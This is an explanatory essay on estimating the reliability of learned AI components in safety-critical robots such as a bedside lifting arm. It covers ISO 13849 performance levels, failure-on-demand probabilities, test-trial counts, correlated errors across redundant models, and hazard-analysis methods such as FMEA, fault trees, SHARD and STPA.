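ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's controls that protect people. The current edition (ISO, 2023) grades each safety function by its rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that remove the protection. A torque sensor fails dangerously if it reads too low, but not if it stops the arm for no reason, which only causes a delay. IDEC lists the limits for the five performance levels, converted here into hours per failure.

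| Performance level | Average operating time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A maker can reach a higher level with better parts, self-tests or a second channel. Engineers measure a self-test by its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures it detects. Before each lift, the arm could check that its torque sensor reads zero when the cradle is empty. If the sensor fails dangerously once per million hours and the check detects 90% of those failures, undetected failures occur once per ten million hours. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the standard's coverage bands as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.

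The standard also sorts circuits into categories. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a set of slides by the safety consultant Doug Nix, explains that the two highest categories, 3 and 4, require duplicated channels as well as self-tests. Suppose each of two channels has an average of ten dangerous failures per million hours. If nobody tests or repairs them during a 2,000-hour year, each has about a 2% chance of failing that year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

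A voltage surge or a leak could disable both channels at once, which is a common-cause failure. If 5% of each channel's failures were of this kind, they would add 0.1% (0.05 × 0.02), which is more than the independent failures contribute. The calculation methods that iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3* summarises therefore include a common-cause factor. They also assume constant failure rates, and users have to check that this fits their system.

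Software has no failure rate in this scheme. The standard instead requires careful design and testing, and the 2023 edition added an annex on avoiding systematic software failures. That edition's software clause allows AI in safety-related controls but explicitly leaves out the specific requirements AI would need. Nix, who advises against using this edition, notes that it has no validation requirements for AI either. A maker could therefore calculate level d for the sensors, computer and brakes used with a pose model. That rating might be correct for all of those parts, but it would not measure how often the model misplaces an elbow.

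### From failures per hour to failures per use

The pose model has the same weights after 5,000 hours as on its first day, so its failure rate doesn't follow a bathtub curve. An hour spent watching an empty bed doesn't make a bad lift more likely. How often the arm fails depends on how many lifts it makes and which patients it lifts. The probability of failure on demand, which is the chance of a wrong result on one use, is a more suitable measure than failures per hour.

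Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain where this probability comes from. They imagine every use that a program could ever face, each with its own probability of coming up. The program handles some of these uses wrongly, and its probability of failure on demand is the sum of their probabilities:

*P*(failure) = Σ *Q*(*x*), summed over every use *x* that the program gets wrong

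Here *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the next use will be *x*. A use is a whole sequence of events, such as a complete lift, not a single camera image.

They also argue that probability applies to systematic faults. A systematic fault causes the same failure whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, but nobody knows when that will happen. The failures are therefore as random as those of a worn part, although the uncertainty comes from the patients rather than the part.

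Nobody can list every possible lift, but a hospital can divide lifts into groups. Suppose that 95% of the lifts on a general ward involve an elbow that straightens normally, and the arm gets 0.1% of these wrong. The other 5% involve an elbow that no longer straightens, as can happen after a stroke, and the arm gets 10% of those wrong. The overall probability of failure is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.006, or 0.6%

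As in the earlier example of the burns unit, a different mix of patients changes the result. If bent elbows account for 40% of lifts on a stroke ward, the same model has a failure probability of

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.041, or 4.1%

At 50 lifts a day, the general ward would have about two wrong lifts a week and the stroke ward about two a day. Littlewood and colleagues make the general point that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it is used in. A torque sensor's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as heat and vibration, but a patient's bent elbow wouldn't raise it sevenfold.

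When converted into failures per hour, these figures are far above the limits set by the performance levels. An arm that makes six lifts an hour on the general ward would make about 0.036 wrong lifts an hour, while level a, the lowest, allows up to 0.0001 dangerous failures an hour. Even if only one wrong lift in 100 endangered the patient, the arm's rate of dangerous failures would be more than three times that limit. To meet level d, it could make no more than one dangerous lift in six million.

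Self-tests are also less useful for AI models. The arm could run its pose model on a stored picture every morning and check the answer. This would reveal a corrupted weight, but a model that has learned to misplace bent elbows would pass every time if the picture showed a straight one. If the picture showed a bent elbow that the model got wrong, the maker would have found the fault before delivery. To calculate diagnostic coverage for AI faults, the maker would also need to know the total number of dangerous errors, which changes with the patients.

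### How many trials a low rate takes

A maker can estimate a model's failure probability by testing it, but the number of trials rises quickly as the target gets lower. If each lift fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent lifts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure probability still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

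(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A maker with 3,000 failure-free lifts can therefore claim a failure probability below 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to operating hours. Level e requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and to show this a maker needs about 30 million hours without one. A single arm running day and night would take more than 3,400 years. A thousand arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

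Makers avoid this problem with hardware because they already have failure rates for the parts, often from many other products that use them. A pose model is usually too specific to one robot to have such data. Littlewood and colleagues note that many software projects set reliability targets higher than their planned testing could confirm. Confirming the requirement for airliner flight control software, usually taken as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, would take three billion failure-free hours.

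The trials also have to be independent. If a maker records 3,000 lifts by lifting each of 60 patients 50 times, and the model's errors depend mostly on the patient's anatomy and dressing, the evidence is closer to 60 trials than 3,000, which would raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 5%.

The trials also have to represent actual use. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 lifts involved bent elbows, and all of them went well. Taken alone, those 150 lifts show only that the failure probability for bent elbows is below 2%. On the stroke ward, where 40% of lifts involve bent elbows, failures in these lifts could make up as much as 0.8% of all lifts, eight times the bound the maker had claimed for every lift. The trials were sound evidence about the general ward, but they included too few bent elbows to support the same claim on the stroke ward.

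### What an update does to the evidence

Each failure-free lift is evidence about the version of the model in use at the time. Fixing a fault in ordinary software usually changes how the program handles a limited set of uses, although Littlewood and colleagues warn that the latest fix may lower reliability. Retraining can adjust all of a model's weights at once, so it may change the outcome for patients who have no connection to the reason for the update. This happened with the X-ray models described earlier, where errors shifted between images while overall accuracy barely changed.

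Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a maker can collect. A fleet of 1,000 arms working 2,000 hours a year accumulates 500,000 hours in three months. Even if none of them fails dangerously in that time, the maker can conclude only that the dangerous failure rate is below about six per million hours, which is level b. If the maker updates the model every quarter and restarts the count each time, it can never demonstrate a higher level from failure-free operation alone.

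A maker doesn't have to discard everything. Each lift that the new version gets wrong is either one that the old version also got wrong or one that the two versions handle differently. This gives a simple limit:

*P*(new version fails) ≤ *P*(old version fails) + *P*(versions differ)

Suppose the old version completed 30,000 independent lifts without a failure, so its failure probability is below 0.01%. The maker then runs the new version on the recorded images, and its elbow position differs noticeably from the old version's in 300 of the lifts, or 1%. On this evidence alone, the new version could fail in up to about 1% of lifts. But people can check those 300 lifts by hand, which is far less work than repeating all 30,000. Some new trials would still be necessary, because recorded images can't show how patients would have reacted to different movements.

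Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, are more optimistic about the traditional measures and propose using failure rates, mean time between failures and the bathtub curve for AI. They treat updated systems as "better than new" because each release aims to outperform the last, but that aim isn't evidence that any particular update succeeded. They acknowledge that a model's performance can decline when the data change and that some of its errors may be impossible to remove.

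The case study uses status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Status pages typically record when a service was slow or unavailable, and a failure rate describes such problems well. But if a robot's pose model responded promptly and put the elbow in the wrong place, the status record would show no fault.

### Why a second model adds less than a second sensor

A maker might guard against errors in one pose model by adding a second and letting the arm move only when both agree. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail at once 0.01% of the time. Two pose models with the same failure rate can fail together much more often than that, even if separate teams develop them without any contact.

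Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why, in a report for NASA. They imagined a large population of programmers writing software to the same specification. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the share of the resulting programs that would fail on it. If someone picks two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that come up in use gives

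*P*(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the usual estimate for independent failures. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, so two such programs fail independently only in that case.

The same reasoning applies to learned models, with training runs in place of programmers. Suppose that 5% of lifts are hard, and each of two pose models fails on 20% of the hard lifts and none of the others. Each model then fails on 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of all lifts. Both fail together on 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.2%. That is 20 times the 0.01% estimated by multiplying the two overall failure rates, even though the models fail independently on any given hard lift.

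A third model helps less than the usual calculation suggests. If the arm follows the majority of three such models, the majority will be wrong in 10.4% of hard lifts, or 0.52% of all lifts. The usual calculation, which assumes that the models fail independently, gives 0.03%. On an input that 60% of models get wrong, voting even makes an error more likely, because the majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

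Eckhardt and Lee contrast this with hardware, where designers assume that duplicated parts don't share a design fault and that each wears out separately. Real pose models may fail together more often than the formula predicts, because their developers often start from the same public photographs. If both models failed on the same fifth of the hard lifts, they would fail together 1% of the time and the second model would add no protection.

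*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out that it also matters whether two wrong answers are the same. If one model places the elbow five centimetres too high and the other five centimetres too low, comparing them reveals the error. But if the edge of a bandage causes both models to place the elbow in the same wrong spot, the comparison detects no error and the robot arm moves.

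### Measured overlap between models

Researchers have measured shared errors in several kinds of AI. In the study closest to a robot's perception, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested object detectors in a driving simulator. They recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras on the car and tried two kinds of duplication, running five different models on one camera's images and running one model on the images from all five cameras. The table shows the average share of objects that every version got wrong, including objects that weren't there.

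| Number of versions | Different models, same camera | Same model, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Using different models helped more than using different cameras, though the cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart and had similar views. If these results from cars also apply to the bedside arm, they suggest that adding a second model would help more than adding a second camera close to the first.

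Their results also show that the detectors YOLOv8n and RT-DETR were both wrong 9.6% of the time. Given how often at least one of them was wrong, both would have been wrong at most 3.4% of the time if their errors were independent, so the real overlap was at least 2.8 times as large. For YOLOv8n and its close relative YOLOv11n, the overlap was at least 4.1 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

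Adding a weak model could also make the combined result worse. The best single model scored 0.588 on a standard detection measure that runs from 0 to 1. Combining four models and keeping only the detections that at least half of them agreed on raised the score to 0.609. Adding a fifth model, the weakest of the group, lowered it to 0.559.

Similar designs appear to share more errors in other image tasks too. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurance companies, trained several kinds of classifier on the same pictures of everyday objects. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common type for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types. The researchers used only 2,000 training pictures and didn't try to make the models accurate, so products trained on much more data may behave differently.

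More accurate models may have more overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

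This matters when a robot plans with one language model and its maker uses another to check the plans. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how varied a group of models is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. These were exam-style questions, so the figures don't carry over directly to choosing a robot's next step.

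Shared errors don't necessarily occur on inputs that people find difficult. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that the images every model misclassified did not appear to be harder for people to label. A nurse might therefore see at once where a patient's elbow is, even when two pose models put it in the same wrong place.

Duplication can still be worthwhile when failures overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They ran the 48 AI-written versions that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came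 from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

They then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, using a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. But the remaining 5,452 groups must have failed about 416 times on average, more than the average single program. When two programs in a group shared a fault, the third added almost nothing, so the benefit depended on which programs were in the group. These were ordinary programs, not learned perception models, but a maker choosing three pose models would face the same uncertainty.

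Choosing versions for their differences can make joint failures rarer. Littlewood and Miller later extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built by different methods, and *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies their extension to image classifiers. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

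For example, suppose a camera model fails on 20% of lifts with bandaged arms, and a check based on joint load fails on 20% of lifts with very light arms. Each group makes up 5% of lifts, no patient belongs to both, and each method fails on 0.1% of all other lifts. Each method then fails on about 1.1% of lifts overall, but both fail together on only about 0.002%, roughly a sixth of the rate expected if their failures were independent. The maker would have to measure this overlap, because two methods that look different may still fail on the same patients.

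### A risk model that treats AI as another component

Some risk analyses add AI to the list of parts that can break. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) models how people and automated controls jointly prevent accidents in process industries such as chemicals. It divides AI failures into systematic, sensor, logic-solver and actuator failures. Under the logic solver (the part that decides what to do), it lists "model uncertainty" alongside insufficient storage and a failed control unit.

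Wen gives model uncertainty a probability of between 2.69% and 5.63%, the same range as network failures, input and output faults, and insufficient storage. The probabilities come from an offshore equipment handbook, expert knowledge and industry practice. The repeated range suggests a generic estimate for this kind of problem, not a measurement of how often any model gave a wrong answer.

Most of what Wen calls AI is ordinary automation, such as pressure controllers and emergency shutdown systems, and the paper explicitly excludes controllers based on machine learning. It is reasonable to put logic failures alongside sensor and actuator failures for the equipment it covers. Applying the same structure to a learned model would be a mistake, because a fixed range can't reflect a change of patients. Wen's upper limit is about twice the lower one, but the bedside arm's failure probability rose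 almost sevenfold between the general ward and the stroke ward.

The case study, a tank that separates gas from liquid, also shows how much the method of combining probabilities can matter. In a simple calculation, Wen multiplies the failure probabilities of four layers of protection: the control system, an operator responding to an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a manual one. The result is one accident in ten million. A more detailed network of causes, which includes dependencies and human factors such as fatigue, gives a probability 76 to 1,100 times as high. The two calculations use different inputs, so dependence between the layers can't explain the whole difference.

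In Wen's account, a person steps in after the AI fails. That works if the failure raises an alarm or is easy to see. If the pose model misplaces an elbow and no alarm sounds, the nurse may not know there is anything to correct, so the probability that a trained operator responds properly to an alarm would be the wrong figure to use.

### Estimating reliability for one ward

Engineers can still measure a learned model's reliability. Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers understand how to choose test cases that represent real use, and that later experience in industry has confirmed some of the resulting predictions. A maker can therefore estimate how reliable the bedside arm will be for a stated pattern of use, although this takes more work than looking up a part's failure rate.

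The maker and the hospital first have to agree on the pattern of patients and tasks, including roughly how often each will occur. They also need a definition of failure that somebody can apply to every lift, such as a cradle more than two centimetres from where it should be. The maker then has to keep the model unchanged during the trials and in use, or do further work after each update.

Suppose the stroke ward admits 30 new patients a week, and the maker counts one randomly chosen lift for each. After ten weeks and 300 patients without a failure, the maker could claim a failure probability below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 patients without a failure, or almost two years. Ten similar wards could provide that many patients in ten weeks, if their patients are also similar.

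These targets are modest compared with level e, but safety engineers have accepted such figures before. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the British regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a risk study found this tolerable. But that system acts only when the reactor approaches a dangerous state, while the bedside arm could make 1,000 lifts in a month.

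Testing groups of patients separately makes the results easier to apply at different hospitals. If the maker reports one failure probability for straight elbows and another for bent ones, each hospital can combine them according to its own mix of patients. But this covers only the groups someone thought to test. A random sample of real lifts also includes patients with glossy film dressings or tattoos, even if nobody listed them in advance. A maker can get both benefits by sampling real lifts at random and adding trials for groups it already suspects are prone to failures.

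The mix of patients then has to stay roughly as agreed, so the hospital needs to keep track of which patients the arm lifts. It could also use failure reports to check the estimate later, provided that staff recognise a wrong lift.

The maker can calculate the risk to patients by multiplying this estimate by the probability that the force cap breaks, but the result is valid only if the cap prevents harm whenever it is working. The case of the bandaged patient showed that it may not, because the harmful push stayed under the cap. If one lift in 1,000 goes wrong and the cap almost never breaks, the multiplication would suggest that patients are extremely safe, even though a faulty lift could still hurt them while the cap is working.

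## Why component-by-component hazard analysis misses AI faults

A failure rate can only be assigned to a failure that someone has already identified, such as a sensor that reads too low. Makers list these failures in a hazard analysis, often by asking how each part of the design could fail. This works well for hardware. For example, Guida, Bertolino and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Major Fault-to-Failure Mechanisms in Harmonic Drives*, analysed the compact gears in the joints of the UR5 cobot and offered the results as a benchmark for predictive maintenance. Engineers have long experience of how gears fail, but nobody has a comparable list of failures for a newly trained pose model.

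### Two rows of an FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a worksheet with a row for each way that a part can fail. In the traditional approach, according to *Assessment of Failures in Collaborative Human-Robot Assembly Workcells*, a group of experts assesses the failures together. They usually give each row three scores from 1 to 10, for how often the failure occurs (*O*), how severe its effect is (*S*) and how likely it is to escape detection (*D*). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

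RPN = *O* × *S* × *D*

The team then deals with the highest numbers first. The table shows how a team might fill in rows for the bedside arm's force sensor and its pose model.

| | Force sensor | Pose model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Measures the load on the cradle | Locates the wrist and elbow |
| Failure mode | Reads half the true force | Gives a wrong output |
| Cause | Drift as the sensor ages | Gap in the training data |
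| Effect | The arm pushes with 30 newtons instead of 15 | The cradle goes to the wrong place |
| Existing check | The sensor must read zero when the cradle is empty | The forearm must have a plausible length |
| Occurrence | 1 | 4 |
| Severity | 7 | 7 |
| Detection | 9 | 5 |
| Risk priority number | 63 | 140 |

The force sensor's row is useful because writing it shows the team that the existing check can't detect this failure. A sensor that reads half the true force still reads zero when there is no load. The team can add a daily test with a known weight, which might lower the detection score from 9 to 2 and the risk priority number from 63 to 14.

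In the pose model's row, "gives a wrong output" covers thousands of different failures, though the row looks as complete as the others. The model could place the elbow a millimetre off or half a metre off, too high or too low, for one image or for the whole lift. These errors have different effects, so a single severity score can't describe them all. The team could reasonably give a severity of 7 to a more specific row, such as "places the elbow five centimetres too high when the forearm is bandaged". But somebody would first have to suspect that bandages are a problem, and the worksheet doesn't help the team think of bandages, film dressings or dark sleeves.

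The occurrence score depends on the patients. If the team scores the general ward from the earlier example as 4, it might score the burns unit as 9. A team that fills in the worksheet during design may not know which wards will use the arm.

The detection score is a guess, because the length check accepted the bandaged arm and detection now depends on whether the nurse notices. An optimistic team might choose 3 and a pessimistic one 10. With a severity of 7, the risk priority number could be anywhere from 84 (4 × 7 × 3) to 630 (9 × 7 × 10), so the team can learn very little from the 140 in the table about how urgent the problem is.

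### The same event as a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. At each level, engineers ask what could cause the event above. An "or" gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an "and" gate means that they must all occur together. For the bedside arm, the event at the top might be "the arm pushes with 30 newtons instead of 15". Any of these branches could lead to it:

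- The force sensor reads half the true force, **and** the daily weight test misses it.
- The nurse chooses the profile for heavy limbs, **and** doesn't notice it on the screen.
- The pose model places the elbow five centimetres too high, **and** the length check accepts the position, **and** nobody stops the arm in time.

Engineers can extend the sensor's branch of a fault tree down to a loose connector or a cracked housing, and they often have failure rates for such parts. The pose model's branch ends at the wrong output because no single one of the model's millions of weights is broken, so engineers have no failed part to look up.

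The "and" gates can also make the arm look safer than it is. Suppose the pose model misplaces the elbow in one lift in 1,000, the length check accepts all of these positions, and the nurse stops nine bad lifts out of ten. Multiplying these rates gives one harmful push in 10,000 lifts. But a thick bandage can hide the elbow from both the camera and the nurse. If all the bad lifts involve bandages and the nurse stops only half of them, the true rate is one in 2,000.

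### An early attempt in medical imaging

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies FMEA and fault trees to a machine learning model that helps physicians interpret scans. The approach comes from radiation therapy, where hospitals already use both methods to manage complicated equipment that can seriously injure patients.

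Their example is a generic workflow in which a scanner produces an image, a model analyses it, and a physician interprets the result and decides on treatment. They reduced the causes of a wrong prediction to three.

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

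On their scale, a detection score of 10 means that more than a fifth of such failures go unnoticed. They chose it because, without evidence from the vendor, a hospital has to assume that the model is unreliable. They also showed, using a model that outlines the liver in CT scans, that good test results wouldn't prove a model reliable. The model did well on its test set, but a carefully calculated change to the image, hardly visible to a person, clearly spoiled the outline.

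The detection score of 3 for improper input seems too low for a robot. Mercolli and colleagues expected the output to look more or less obviously wrong when the input was outside the model's valid range. However, a pose model may output an ordinary-looking arm for an amputee. Changing the detection score to 10 would raise the risk priority number for this row from 30 to 100.

In Mercolli and colleagues' fault tree, a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise the error. The team would therefore lower the detection score in a second round of the analysis. They don't give a new score for that row, but they use 2 for a faulty output at the interpretation step. Using 2 here would reduce the row's risk score from 240 to 48, with no change to the model.

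They acknowledge that this leaves a single barrier between the model's error and the patient, and suggest that hospitals also test the model regularly on their own images, including corrupted ones. Such tests could reveal changes after an update. They also warn against using their scores as a reference for a real analysis, because the scores are subjective. They question whether multiplying the scores is meaningful. For example, a frequent nuisance scored 10 × 2 × 3 and a rare fatal failure scored 1 × 10 × 6 would both come to 60.

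### From reading a scan to stopping an arm

In this example, physicians can study a scan before anyone treats the patient, and the model can't act by itself. Mercolli and colleagues say their method would also work for a model that acts directly, with the scores and safeguards adjusted. It would, but the adjustment may remove most of the protection.

Suppose the bedside arm raises its cradle at ten centimetres a second. A target five centimetres too high adds half a second of movement. If the nurse needs one second to see the problem and press stop, the arm will finish pushing before the nurse can stop it. The fault tree still has its "and" gate, but the second condition is now almost always met, and the detection score goes back up to 10.

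At one centimetre a second, the same error would take five seconds to develop, and a nurse watching could probably stop it. The maker could also ask the nurse to confirm the elbow's position before the lift, which is closer to reviewing a scan. But the nurse would confirm only the first position, and the model calculates a new one many times a second.

### The MammoBot study

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot using two methods that don't start from broken parts. MammoBot is a research prototype that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during breast-screening X-rays. Patients have to hold awkward positions for the image, and staff can't hold them in place because of the radiation. Instead, two robot arms support the patient with padded supports that go under the patient's arms. A thermal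 camera system, chosen over ordinary cameras for privacy, estimates the patient's posture, and force sensors at the robot's wrists help adjust how firmly it holds.

The team first mapped the screening procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility, and consulted representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. The resulting diagram has eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with decision points between them. At one, the robot may move only if its planned path is valid.

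Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then worked together to apply SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which uses five guide words to prompt people to think of ways a step could go wrong. For the step in which the robot plans its path, they came up with the following.

| Guide word | What could go wrong | Hazard level |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot produces no plan | Medium |
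| Commission | It produces a plan when it should be blocked from doing so | High |
| Early | It plans before the patient's posture has settled | High |
| Late | It takes too long to plan | Annoyance |
| Value | The plan contains wrong angles, units or scales | High |

The full analysis lists 77 such deviations and rates 33 of them high, meaning they could plausibly lead to patient harm, unsafe movement or unintended radiation. Acting too early is rated high at seven points in the procedure. Acting too late is rated high at only two points, when the robot is slow to detect a fault and when it is slow to obey a request to stop. Most other delays only keep the patient waiting.

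The second method was system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular situation. A command can be unsafe because someone gives it at the wrong moment, fails to give it, or lets it continue too long. The team listed 35 unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. A radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking the safety margins, or take the X-ray before the patient is still. A patient might move before the robot has returned to a safe position. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any step, such as misreading a status indicator or trusting the automation too much. Patients would encounter the robot only once every three years, so they can't be expected to learn from practice.

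Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards come from poor timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken parts. The analysis supports this as a description of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often each cause would occur. The team used STPA only for human actions and left technical faults to SHARD, so all 35 unsafe actions were necessarily human. They also believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards, but the study doesn't test this because they deliberately avoided overlap between the two analyses.

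### What the team changed

The team added constraints to all 19 of the project's original requirements. For example, one requirement was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. Now the robot can respond only once the system and the patient are ready and the posture is valid. Requests to stop now have a separate high-priority channel that doesn't depend on the state of the screen. X-rays are possible only when the posture is stable, the robot's arms are still and the patient is ready.

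Eight requirements are new. One is that no single user action may start a movement, take an X-ray or release the patient. Others require a waiting period after any change of posture, and a new check of the posture, path and patient after any interruption. The robot must also show when an automated decision is still provisional.

Stefanakos and colleagues say that these requirements for a prototype are not evidence that it is safe. They based the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, and still have to test whether the finished system enforces the rules.

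### Which MammoBot hazards are AI faults

Only a few of the hazards would count as AI faults. The table compares some of them with other causes, assuming that the posture and speech software uses learned models, as such software usually does.

| Hazard | Hazard level | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The software misclassifies the patient's posture | High | AI fault, if the patient and room are within the specification |
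| Speech recognition misses a request to stop | High | AI fault, on the same condition |
| Speech recognition detects a request to stop that nobody made | Low | AI fault, but the robot only stops unnecessarily |
| Calibration drift produces wrong posture angles | High | Mechanical fault |
| The radiographer approves an unsafe plan without a full review | High | Human cause |
| The arm moves before the patient is ready | High | Missing requirement or ordinary software fault |
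| The patient moves suddenly because the robot startles them | High | Interaction problem |

The last hazard fits none of the four causes well. Stefanakos and colleagues list it as a patient error, but being startled by a robot isn't really a mistake. The robot may also have moved as designed, so the problem comes from the combination of the robot's movement and the patient's reaction.

Premature movement would need a different label in a robot whose learned policy decides when to move, because it can be an AI fault. The policies tested in HRIBench often started before the person had finished giving a signal. A guide word such as "early" therefore describes what went wrong but not why.

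The SHARD entry for a misclassified posture has much the same weakness as the FMEA row for the bedside arm. It lists misclassification, a blocked view and poor lighting as possible causes. It recommends combining infrared and depth sensing, asking the operator to confirm the posture and making detection more robust. All of this is sensible, but the entry doesn't identify which patients' postures the software would misclassify.

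Some of the new rules would still limit the harm. If the estimated posture keeps jumping between two positions, the robot has to wait for it to settle. But neither this rule nor the one that blocks movement when confidence is low would help if the software makes the same error with high confidence in every image because of a patient's body shape. The radiographer then has to notice the error when reviewing the posture and the planned path. This is more realistic than expecting a nurse to stop the bedside arm within a second, because MammoBot needs approval before it moves.

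### Applying STPA to the robot's own commands

STPA can also cover commands that come from software. In its usual form, it treats both people and automated controllers as sources of unsafe commands. For the bedside arm, a team could take the policy's command "raise the cradle" and ask when it would be unsafe:

- The policy gives the command when the forearm is already high enough.
- It fails to give the command when the nurse lets go and the forearm needs support.
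- It gives the command while the nurse is still fastening the cradle.
- It continues the movement after the patient has tried to pull away.

The team then looks for reasons the policy might do each of these things. For example, the policy might do the first because it has the wrong position for the elbow. To prevent harm, the team might require the arm to measure the forearm's weight at the start of a lift and never push with more than five newtons above that weight. If the forearm weighs 15 newtons, the limit would be 20, so the arm would stop before it reached the 30 newtons in the example of the bandaged patient.

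Nobody had to think of bandages to write this rule, and it would apply equally if a film dressing or a tattoo had caused the error. The team only had to identify a dangerous movement, not the specific model failure that the FMEA row required. They still have to imagine the right situations, though, and if nobody thinks of a drip line across the forearm, they won't write a rule that protects it.

### Versions of FMEA adapted to AI

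Other researchers have kept FMEA and tried to adapt it to learned models, which ordinary FMEA for cobots may not include. *Safety Assessment of Human-Robot Collaborations Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Haggy, Philip and colleagues, 2024) analyses a robot that helps a worker assemble toy trucks. Its examples of robot-related hazards are mechanical failure, software bugs and inadequate maintenance, none of which describes a model that has learned the wrong thing.

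*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) starts from a car-industry handbook that lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. The paper adds an eighth, for a function that comes too early, and explains how the list applies to different kinds of output. For example, a distance can be too large or too small, but a speed limit is one of a fixed set of values, so it is either right or wrong.

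The paper's example is a cruise control that reads traffic signs. It could recognise the speed limit correctly but overestimate the distance to the sign, so the paper analyses the two outputs separately. For the bedside arm, this approach would divide "wrong output" into an elbow position that is too high, too low, late or missing in some images. That makes the effects much easier to assess but doesn't help with the causes, since "too high" could apply to any patient. The categories can also be awkward. A wrong speed limit counts as a "partial function", even though a car that reads 120 in a 30 zone has produced a complete and dangerous output.

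*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for analysing how developers make a model instead of what the model does. The method comes from Torc Robotics, which works on self-driving vehicles, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. It divides development into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. At the first step, for example, developers may request incomplete data, and one remedy is to consult people who know the field. At the tenth, they may test the model on unrepresentative data, and the remedy is to test it in real conditions.

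This could help with the bandaged arm. A nurse reviewing the data request would probably point out that many patients have dressings, and the developers could collect the missing pictures before training. A row about a missing group of patients is also easier to act on than one about a wrong output. But someone still has to know which groups matter, and the template leaves each team to set its own scores for severity, occurrence and detection.

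Some of the suggested remedies are weak. The template's remedy for poorly chosen input features is to document how the developers transformed the data. Good records would help them trace a problem later but wouldn't correct it. Schmitt and colleagues list many benefits of their method but acknowledge that they haven't yet demonstrated them in a worked example.

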